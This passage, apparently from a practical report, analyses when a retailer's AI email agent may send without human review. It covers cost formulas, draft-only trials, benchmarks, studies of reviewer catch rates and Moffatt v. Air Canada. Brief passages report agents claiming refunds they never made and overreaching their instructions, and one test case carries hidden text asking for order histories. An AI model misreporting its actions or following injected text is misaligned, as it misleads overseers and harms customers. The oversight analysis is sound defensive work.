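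The cost of delay is hard to estimate because it depends on the email. A refund confirmation that arrives at four o'clock instead of noon costs the retailer almost nothing, but a late reply to a cancellation request costs a good deal if the parcel leaves the warehouse while the reply is waiting for approval. The value of the reviewer's time is also uncertain. If the hours freed would go to difficult complaints, as some did at Alibaba, each review costs the retailer the value of the complaint work it displaces, which may be more than $1.

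### Rare losses and errors that arrive together

The L in the formula is an average, and a typical wrong send may cost a very different amount. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong sends cost the retailer $20 each and the hundredth costs $20,000 because it discloses something serious. The average is about $220. At that average, review is worth its cost, but a manager who looked at a handful of wrong sends would almost certainly see only $20 mistakes and decide to stop reviewing. A test on 500 emails would turn up about five errors, with only a 5% chance that any of them was a $20,000 one.

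If a fixed template and a recipient check make the $20,000 mistake impossible, the average falls back to $20 and nobody needs to read the emails. The best argument for narrow permissions is that they can prevent the rare large losses that a reviewer would catch only some of the time.

Errors can also share a cause. An agent that makes 100 unrelated mistakes a month, at $89 each, costs the retailer $8,900 a month. A second agent might make no mistakes for 99 months and then, because of a faulty refund template, get all 10,000 emails wrong in the hundredth. Both agents have a long-run error rate of 1% and an average cost of $8,900 a month, so the formula gives the same answer for both. But the second agent costs $890,000 in a single month, which might bankrupt the company, and testing during the first 99 months would have shown no errors.

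Review works differently against errors like these because catching one can stop the rest. Reviewing one email in 20 as they go out costs the retailer $500 a month. If the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty emails they check, each faulty email has a 3% chance of being caught, so on average about 33 go out before the reviewer notices. That is roughly a tenth of a day's email. This estimate assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent, which they may not be. A reviewer who hasn't heard that the returns deadline changed will approve every email with the old one. Sampling also doesn't help much with the notice to 6,000 customers, because every copy goes out at once.

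*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models another way in which errors multiply, when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. The retailer's agent might give a customer the wrong deadline, read that email in the thread a week later and repeat it. In the model, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them and β measures how strongly errors spread. Review always works. The expected cost per action is

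(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything when h is greater than c, and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, and h is less than c, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is

a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh),

as long as this is no more than 1. In the worked example, the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm rose to half the review cost and errors spread as strongly as before, the share would drop to 39%. These percentages depend on a value of β that few companies could estimate. Still, the model gives a reason to keep reviewing some emails in a class that falls below the break-even loss.

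### When others bear part of the loss

So far L has meant the whole loss, no matter who bears it, but a company will naturally count only its own share. If the retailer bears a quarter of each loss, it compares pr × L/4 with c + d, so its break-even loss is four times as high, at about $667.

When a wrong send does between $167 and $667 of total harm, the retailer gains by dropping reviews that prevent more loss than they cost. Suppose a wrong send does $400 of harm, $100 of it to the retailer. Each review costs $1 and prevents $2.40 of expected loss, but only 60 cents of that would have fallen on the retailer. Sending without review therefore saves the retailer 40 cents an email and costs customers and others $1.80. Across 10,000 emails a month, the retailer gains $4,000 and everyone else loses $18,000.

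The retailer can choose unreviewed sending without being careless or dishonest. Its managers may have measured every input properly and applied the rule correctly, but only to the costs in their own accounts. Making the retailer pay for more of the harm would change the decision, but better testing wouldn't.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of what accidents cost and what people spend on avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

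The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider for many wrong sends. The retailer chooses the tier, writes the template and knows that its returns deadline changed on Tuesday. Customers could check every deadline against the website, but 10,000 of them doing so would spend far more time than one employee updating a document. Someone whose order history goes to the wrong person can't prevent the error. If the retailer bears the full loss in these cases, its break-even loss is $167 again, and it has no reason to prefer a tier that is cheap only for itself.

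Some faults are cheaper for the vendor to prevent than for deployers. If a bug in the agent product occasionally swaps two recipients, the vendor can fix the code once, while each deployer would have to pay someone to check every address. Leaving that loss with deployers gives the vendor less reason to fix the bug. But if the vendor paid for every wrong send, including those caused by a retailer's outdated returns document, the retailer would have no financial reason to review anything.

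The best way to allocate losses therefore depends on the kind of error, and the law may allocate them differently. The retailer and its vendor can divide losses between themselves by contract, but the person whose order history was sent to the wrong recipient has no contract with either of them.

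## Testing an agent before it sends alone

The retailer can measure its agent's error rate with a draft-only trial, in which the agent drafts replies to real mail but can't send them. It can't look the rate up, because the rate depends on the retailer's own customers, documents and kinds of email.

### Running a draft-only trial

The retailer writes down what counts as an error before the trial starts, because someone keen to launch the agent may be tempted to call a wrong deadline a matter of wording. A workable rule is that a draft is an error if sending it would have cost money, disclosed something it shouldn't have, or forced the company to write again to correct it. A stiff greeting or a needless apology counts only as an edit.

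The agent drafts a reply to each incoming message while employees answer customers as usual, preferably without seeing the draft. Software logs the draft, the recipient and every tool call. A scorer later marks each draft as clean, needing edits or wrong. Counting drafts that only need edits as errors would make the agent look much worse than it is.

The scorer has to check the order record as well as the agent's reply, because an agent can write "I've refunded your $89" without having called the refund tool. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 simulated business tasks. For the four systems checked both ways, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

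Nylas recommends following the draft-only run with a dry run on at least 100 real messages. The developer keeps every limit active and disables only the final call to the mail system. This also tests the recipient list and the volume cap. Neither run tests a whole conversation, though, because the customer's next message responds to the employee's reply, not the agent's draft.

The retailer should report results by class of email. Suppose two weeks of drafts in four classes came out like this.

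| Class | Drafts | Edits | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | 3,000 | 40 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Refunds under $100 | 500 | 60 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Warranty answers | 200 | 70 | 6 | about 6% |
| Meeting confirmations | 60 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

Overall, the agent got 6 of 3,760 drafts wrong, or 0.16%. That average hides a 3% error rate in warranty answers.

### The statistics of a clean trial

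No errors in 500 drafts doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the drafts are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent writes 100 test drafts without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With a higher rate, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. After 500 drafts without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which would still mean 60 wrong sends a month for an agent that sends 10,000 emails. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts without an error.

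Nylas advises companies to run the agent in draft-only mode for at least 14 days, and to keep the human reviewer if the agent would have sent even one wrong email in that time. Because the rule sets a number of days instead of a number of drafts, it is lax for small mailboxes and very strict for large ones. A company with 36 emails a day would collect about 500 drafts, and an agent that gets one email in 1,000 wrong would have a 61% chance of passing. The retailer would collect about 4,700 drafts, and the same agent would have less than a 1% chance.

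It is better to work out the number of drafts from the harm an error would do. Review stops being worth its cost when the error rate falls below (c + d) ÷ (rL), the break-even condition rearranged. The number of clean drafts needed to put the bound at that rate is

n = 3rL ÷ (c + d).

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs $1, an agent needs 160 drafts without an error before it sends refund emails alone, given that a refund error costs $89. The 500 drafts in the table are more than enough. If an error costs $1,667, the agent needs 3,000. Meeting confirmations qualify after 60 drafts, even though the upper bound on their error rate is 5%, because a wrong meeting time costs so little.

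A single error needn't end the trial, because one error in about 4,750 drafts supports the same 0.1% bound as none in 3,000. But the retailer should choose the trial's length in advance. If it plans 3,000 drafts and extends to 4,750 only when it finds an error, the chance of passing an agent whose true error rate is 0.1% rises from 5% to about 8%.

Two assumptions behind 3/n are often false. One is that the scorer notices every error. If she notices only 60% of them, 500 drafts in which she found no errors are still consistent with an error rate as high as 1%. The retailer can estimate her catch rate by planting some wrong drafts. The other assumption is that the drafts are independent. Running the same 100 emails 30 times doesn't produce 3,000 independent drafts, and a trial in June won't include emails about Christmas returns.

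### Test cases for rare, costly errors

By the same formula, an error that costs $20,000 would need 36,000 clean drafts, which is more than three and a half months of all the retailer's mail. Nobody is going to run that trial. The retailer has to build the situations in which such an error could happen and see what the agent does. For example:

- two customers with the same surname have ordered the same grinder;
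- an order is 31 days old, or cost exactly $100;
- last year's returns policy sits in the folder beside the current one;
- a customer who has refused marketing asks what else the company sells;
- a message contains hidden text asking for the last ten orders;
- somebody asks for her husband's order history from a new address.

Researchers build tests in the same way. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on requests they ought to refuse. For each of two simulated companies, it includes 80 queries asking for other customers' details, 80 for internal figures and 80 for confidential company knowledge. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts current and outdated guidance side by side in a set of 789 documents based on a payments company's procedures. The researchers also tested their grading software on runs made to break a rule, to make sure it rejected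 them.

A test's expected answers need checking too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer service test.

The retailer chose these cases for their difficulty, so they don't show how often errors occur in real mail. They are good for finding out which errors are possible. Passing them is weaker evidence, since ten clean runs of one case don't rule out a 26% failure rate on it. For the worst errors, the cases are most useful for confirming that the software's limits work.

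### How agents do on published tests

A company can also look at benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. τ-bench, from 2024, became the template for customer service benchmarks. In it, a model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent must follow a written policy while using tools to look up or change records. The retail part has 115 tasks, including cancellations, returns and address changes, according to *CAST* (2026). Researchers often report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts.

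Models now score nearly 100% on some successors to τ-bench. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecom tasks. The newer banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 tasks and 698 documents, with each task requiring 18.6 documents on average. In March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%.

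Three other 2026 benchmarks repeated their tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Average success | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench, 555 tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox, 507 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| BizAgentBench, 50 tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 attempts) |

The Thinkingbox figures come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which simulated work in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on each task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually did so on 47.5% of tasks, so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. That is fairly good news for a company that sorts its email by class, because it can keep reviewing the classes in which the agent fails. Kimi-K3 averaged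 57.4% but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time, so its failures were more scattered and would be harder to separate out for review.

None of these scores measures the rate of wrong sends. The researchers chose demanding tasks, many of which need a long series of actions, and an agent fails if it leaves one out. The retailer's delivery emails are far easier. Still, customer support was the weakest of the nine areas that Banerjee and colleagues tested, with an average of 56.4% across 16 systems. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in τ-bench conversations for every model they tested, which supports letting ordinary code look up the refund amount.

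Confidentiality seems to have improved, though these tests all measure it differently. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that models had almost no awareness of confidentiality unless prompted, and that prompting often made them worse at their tasks. The best agents at the time completed about 58% of tasks that took one exchange and 35% of those that took several. In the 2026 tests by Banerjee and colleagues, agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of the runs that included one, such as a ban on using another customer's details, but finished the job correctly in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing breaks few rules, so the first figure makes agents look more reliable than they are. Even so, breaking a prohibition in 8.8% of runs is far too often for an agent that can send order histories to any address.

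Office benchmarks are less useful for this decision. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks and gives credit for partial completion. An email with the right amount but the wrong recipient might earn points and still cause the full harm of a wrong send. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks, and only one, AutomationBench, has a safety component. It runs 600 workflows with misleading records and business rules, and checks the final state of the records.

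### Rules for promotion and demotion

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, and demand more of agents that work unattended. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, they argue, but is unacceptable on its own. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The retailer can follow the same principle with a rule for each class of email. It promotes a class to autonomous sending when:

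1. the class has enough clean drafts for the harm an error would do;
2. the agent has made no serious error in the constructed cases, over several runs and with the messages reworded;
3. the software blocked every forbidden send in the dry run.

Whoever approves the agent to send alone should see all three results. The agent should then start slowly. Nylas suggests 5 emails an hour on the first day, compared with its usual cap of 50.

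Demotion should be quicker than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion costs the retailer only about $1 an email in review. One disclosure to a stranger should put the whole class back under approval that day. For cheaper errors, the retailer can set a threshold. Suppose it sends about 1,000 refund emails a month, has a person check 100 of them at random, and demotes the class if three or more are wrong. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would trigger a demotion in about 1.4% of months. If the rate jumped to 5%, the retailer would catch it within the month 88% of the time. At 2%, it would do so only 32% of the time, so small declines take months to detect with a sample of this size.

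Someone also has to be able to stop the agent immediately. Nylas recommends a single switch, stored outside the agent's program, that stops sending but lets the agent keep reading mail. Once sending stops, the retailer needs enough reviewers to handle the queue, which is a problem if it reassigned them all when it let the agent send that class of email alone.

### Retesting after a change

The 3/n bound applies only to the agent that wrote the drafts, so it no longer applies if the vendor changes the model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of tasks and the older GPT-5.4 completed 65.4%. The gap was widest in car insurance, where the newer model scored 46.6% and the older one 62.7%, but the newer model was slightly ahead in support for a consulting firm's staff. An upgrade can therefore make one class of email better and another worse. The retailer should ask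 its vendor to give notice before changing the model, or to let the retailer stay on a fixed version.

A new prompt is also a reason to retest the agent. Rabanser and colleagues reworded task instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models were sensitive to the wording. New documents are a risk too, because the agent may use ones that don't apply to the task. In BizAgentBench, one agent opened an average of 20.1 different documents per task when the reference solutions needed 5.4, and some of the extra ones covered similar products with different rules. If the retailer uploads a returns policy for wholesale customers, the agent may quote it to a retail customer who bought one grinder.

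The retailer can retest a new version without repeating the whole trial. It can run the constructed cases before it switches, then give the new version the stored emails from the last trial and read only the drafts that differ in substance from those it has already scored. If many differ, the retailer returns that class of email to approval until it has enough new clean drafts. For refunds, at about 36 a day, that takes less than a week. Stored emails contain no questions about products the company has only recently started selling, so some drafts replying to new emails are worth checking even when few of the old drafts change. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time even when nobody has changed the agent, because its surroundings change.

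## Whether human approval catches wrong emails

The approval tier protects customers only if the reviewer notices wrong drafts. The retailer's 250 hours of review a month, spread over 21 working days, mean about 12 hours of reading a day for 476 drafts. If one person does the job and reviews for six hours a day, she has 45 seconds per draft, half the time assumed so far. If difficult complaints take half of those six hours, she has 23 seconds, which is enough to read a short email but not to open the order. The approval log would look the same in every case, because it records only that a person released each message.

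Reviewers spend even longer on drafts that need editing. Doctors who answer patients from AI drafts do much the same work as the retailer's reviewer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed edits and that time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians in one study saved about 20 seconds a reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, says that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

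The retailer's emails are simpler, and fewer than 5% of the drafts in its trial needed edits. But 35% of the warranty answers needed them, so 90 seconds is probably too little time to review the emails that most need it.

### What happens when people check a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on this bias. It reports that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and concludes that training and instructions can't prevent it. The paper also reviews complacency, in which people stop watching an automated task closely because other work competes for their attention. Practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and a reviewer who answers complaints between approvals is working under the conditions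 that produce it.

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, found the same weakness in government. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that make a person oversee an algorithm, and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Businesses also assume that people can do this oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depend mainly on human evaluation.

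In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The company would therefore learn very little from asking the retailer's reviewer whether she feels sure of her approvals.

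Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Knowledge of the subject seemed to help, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are a reason to choose a reviewer who knows the returns policy well over one who knows the software well.

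*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a setting closer to office email. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, taking about eight seconds per decision. Most (79%) stopped the agent from announcing their trip publicly, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport. Some may have wanted the call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

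That figure is close to the 60% assumed for the retailer's reviewer, but Yan's participants had an easier job. Each request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. The retailer's reviewer is looking for one wrong draft in a hundred, and that draft may look like the rest.

### What approval data from coding agents can tell an email team

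The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

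A high approval rate proves little by itself, however. If 1% of the retailer's drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. A better comparison is Anthropic's figure for plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object to some things, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a second model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. At a catch rate of 13.6%,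 the retailer's break-even loss would be about $735 instead of $167.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not have harmed them, and developers might protect their own projects more carefully. Still, the decline over a session should worry the retailer, whose reviewer would reach her fiftieth draft in less than 40 minutes.

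Experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, as reported by Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9% over the same range of experience. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may only be users adjusting the settings to their preferences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the pattern as oversight changing form with experience rather than disappearing.

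Email leaves much less room for this kind of oversight. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a job, but nobody can stop an email after the software sends it.

The coding data show that people approve dangerous requests and get worse at refusing them as requests accumulate. They don't give a catch rate for email, which could be higher or lower. People might catch more errors in email because drafts are in plain language, while coding requests can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do. People might also catch fewer errors in email, because nothing in a draft shows that its returns deadline is last year's, whereas the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was visible on the screen.

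People may also be more careful with text that others will read. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code work without approvals on all his own code. When it reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. He is one user in a vendor's customer story, but the retailer also has to distinguish between an agent's other work and the text it sends to people.

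### Errors that don't show in the draft

A reviewer can catch some errors by reading the draft. For others, she has to open another record.

| Error | Where the reviewer would find it |
|---|---|
| Flippant tone in a reply about an injury | The draft |
| Promise of free repairs for life | The draft |
| Second half of the customer's question ignored | The customer's message |
| Refund agreed for the wrong order | The order record |
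| Last year's returns deadline | The current policy |
| Reply addressed to another customer with the same surname | The address on the order |
| "I've refunded your $89" when the agent hasn't | The log of the agent's tool calls |

Suppose 60 of the month's 100 wrong drafts read well and contain errors that show only when checked against a record. A reviewer who reads every draft carefully but opens no records can catch at most 40. If she opened the order, the policy and the log each time, a review might take three minutes, and reviewing the whole queue would take 500 hours a month.

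Medicine offers evidence that review can work well when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor can usually check such a note against her memory of the patient, but the retailer's reviewer has no memory of a grinder sold 24 days ago. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong.

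*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a similar small case. Six physicians worked from the same AI draft, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five removed the false entry, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

Ordinary code can check most of the records in the table, and it doesn't become less accurate after hundreds of drafts. AWS recommends running automated checks like these before anything reaches human reviewers, so that they see only the ambiguous cases.

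### Raising the catch rate

A reviewer with fewer drafts can spend longer on each one. If the retailer moves 8,000 routine emails a month to the autonomous tier, one person working six hours a day has nearly four minutes for each of the remaining 2,000. If those 2,000 include 90 of the 100 wrong drafts, about one in 22 of the drafts she reviews is wrong, instead of one in 100.

That may help her stay alert. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

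*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending her every action can be less safe than sending her fewer. The paper calculated this result rather than testing it on people, and Yan's experiment doesn't support it. Two other designs in that experiment cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 or 11, but people using them blocked no more of the agent's overreach. In the design where people wrote their own standing rules, they blocked 20 percentage points less. However, 18 requests are hardly enough to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with 476.

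It also matters which drafts remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two vendors whose agents make equally few mistakes could leave the retailer with very different amounts of reviewing.

If the approval screen shows the source beside each claim, the reviewer doesn't have to look it up. For a deadline, the screen can show the current policy, and for an order, it can show the customer, date and price. Ordinary code should fetch these records, because an agent that wrote its reply from last year's policy would probably offer that same policy as its source, and the reviewer would see no mismatch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports a warning from Google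 DeepMind that attackers may use harmless-looking summaries to target reviewers who trust the system.

AWS suggests including the agent's reasoning, its past actions and an impact assessment in each approval request, but gives no evidence that this helps reviewers catch more errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that greater transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. A reviewer with 45 seconds has time to compare two dates but not to read a page of reasoning, and persuasive reasoning may do more harm than good.

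The retailer can find out by putting 50 wrong drafts into the queue each month, marked so that the software can't send them even if the reviewer approves them. In Anthropic's experiment, too, approving the false request ran nothing. The planted drafts should include the kinds of error in the table, in proportions close to those in the draft-only trial, because a set of rude emails would be easy to catch and would inflate the score. They should also arrive at different times of day. Reviewers should know that the company plants drafts, but not when.

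If the reviewer stops 30 of the 50, her catch rate is probably somewhere between 45% and 74%. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong emails from one who catches 13.6%, and reading the extra drafts costs about $50. The retailer can then add the policy panel and see whether the rate improves the next month.

Planting errors may also raise the catch rate if reviewers learn what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before giving them three more. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that increase, because the study had no control group without feedback.

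Sampling emails after they are sent can't protect the recipients, but the checker can spend five minutes on each because no queue is waiting. Checking 500 emails takes about 42 hours and costs about $1,670. Sampling is a poor way to measure the reviewer because one month's sample contains too few errors. It should contain about two if she catches 60% of errors and about five if she catches none, and those counts are too close to tell apart. Sampling is better at finding errors that nobody thought to plant.

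A second reviewer makes sense for large commitments such as the settlement offer. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but often they will be related. If both read the draft and neither opens the records, they will miss the same errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals.

The second person should therefore do different work from the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The retailer could have a manager read the customer's file and write down the most the company should pay before she sees the draft. Ten 15-minute checks a month would cost $100 at $40 an hour.

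The same paper argues that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, and recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their knowledge of the work. The advice on training is hard to reconcile with the 2010 finding that training can't prevent automation bias, though it might still help a tired reviewer notice that she should stop. Keeping up reviewers' knowledge is easier to arrange. A reviewer who writes some warranty answers herself each week has to look up the current terms, so she is more likely to notice when a draft gets them wrong.

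### Whether poor review is better than none

A reviewer who stops 20 out of 100 wrong emails spares 20 customers. If nothing else changes, this is better than stopping none, and the company only has to decide whether it is worth her salary.

Having a reviewer may make other people less careful. A developer may leave out the recipient check, or a manager may put off updating the returns document, because a person reads every draft. Out of 100 wrong drafts, a reviewer with a 20% catch rate lets 80 through. If other people's carelessness raises the number of wrong drafts to 125, 100 go out, as many as if there had been no reviewer and everyone had stayed careful. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, a rise to 116 wrong drafts is enough to cancel the reviewer's benefit.

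We can only guess how often this happens in customer service. Green argues that human oversight of government algorithms lets vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm those algorithms cause, which would weaken their reasons for preventing it. He would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For the retailer, that would mean planting errors in emails and measuring what share its reviewers catch before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

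Burdensome review can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking. An email reviewer with 476 drafts to clear can use a "select all" box to approve them without reading them, so the retailer should leave that box out of the approval screen.

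None of this justifies removing a weak reviewer from warranty answers and letting the agent send them alone. The retailer avoids most of the carelessness if it keeps the reviewer but sets the recipient checks, value limits and volume caps as though nobody were reading the drafts.

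## What a company owes when its agent makes a false promise

When neither the software nor the reviewer catches a false promise, the customer receives an email that looks like any other from the company and may act on it. Whether the company has to pay depends mostly on what the customer could reasonably believe, and very little on how the company produced the email. The best-known case concerned an airline's chatbot, and the amount in dispute was less than C$1,000.

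### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and spent months emailing the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

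The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that all of these were true. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

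The decision is famous for the argument that a chatbot is "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Schneier and Sanders (2026) attribute those words to Air Canada in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, but they are Rivers's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. Air Canada had argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this a remarkable submission and rejected it, holding that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

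Rivers valued each flight at C$380 plus taxes and fees, because an Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about that much by phone. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. The fares and taxes it lists give damages of C$670.88.

Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and Rivers decided this claim on written submissions, with no lawyer on either side. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether the chatbot ran on a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms without providing a copy.

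A better-prepared company might have argued that its terms overrode what the chatbot said, or that it had tested the chatbot carefully. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, so evidence of careful testing, such as records of a draft-only trial, could help a good deal against that claim, but it would not be a defence to a contract claim.

### Contract and misrepresentation

Suppose a clerical error in the retailer's records makes a 50-day-old order look 20 days old. The agent emails the customer to say that her order qualifies for a refund and that the company will return her $89 if she posts the broken grinder back. She pays $12 for postage. When the parcel arrives, an employee notices the real order date and refuses the refund.

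Apart from any warranty claim, her best argument is that the email was an offer, which she accepted by posting the grinder. Courts generally ask how a reasonable recipient would have read a message, so the company's private intentions don't help it. In common-law countries, each side usually must give something in return for the other's promise, and she gave up the grinder. A promise of a $50 goodwill payment with nothing asked in return would be harder to enforce as a contract, although a court may still hold the company to it if she reasonably relied on it.

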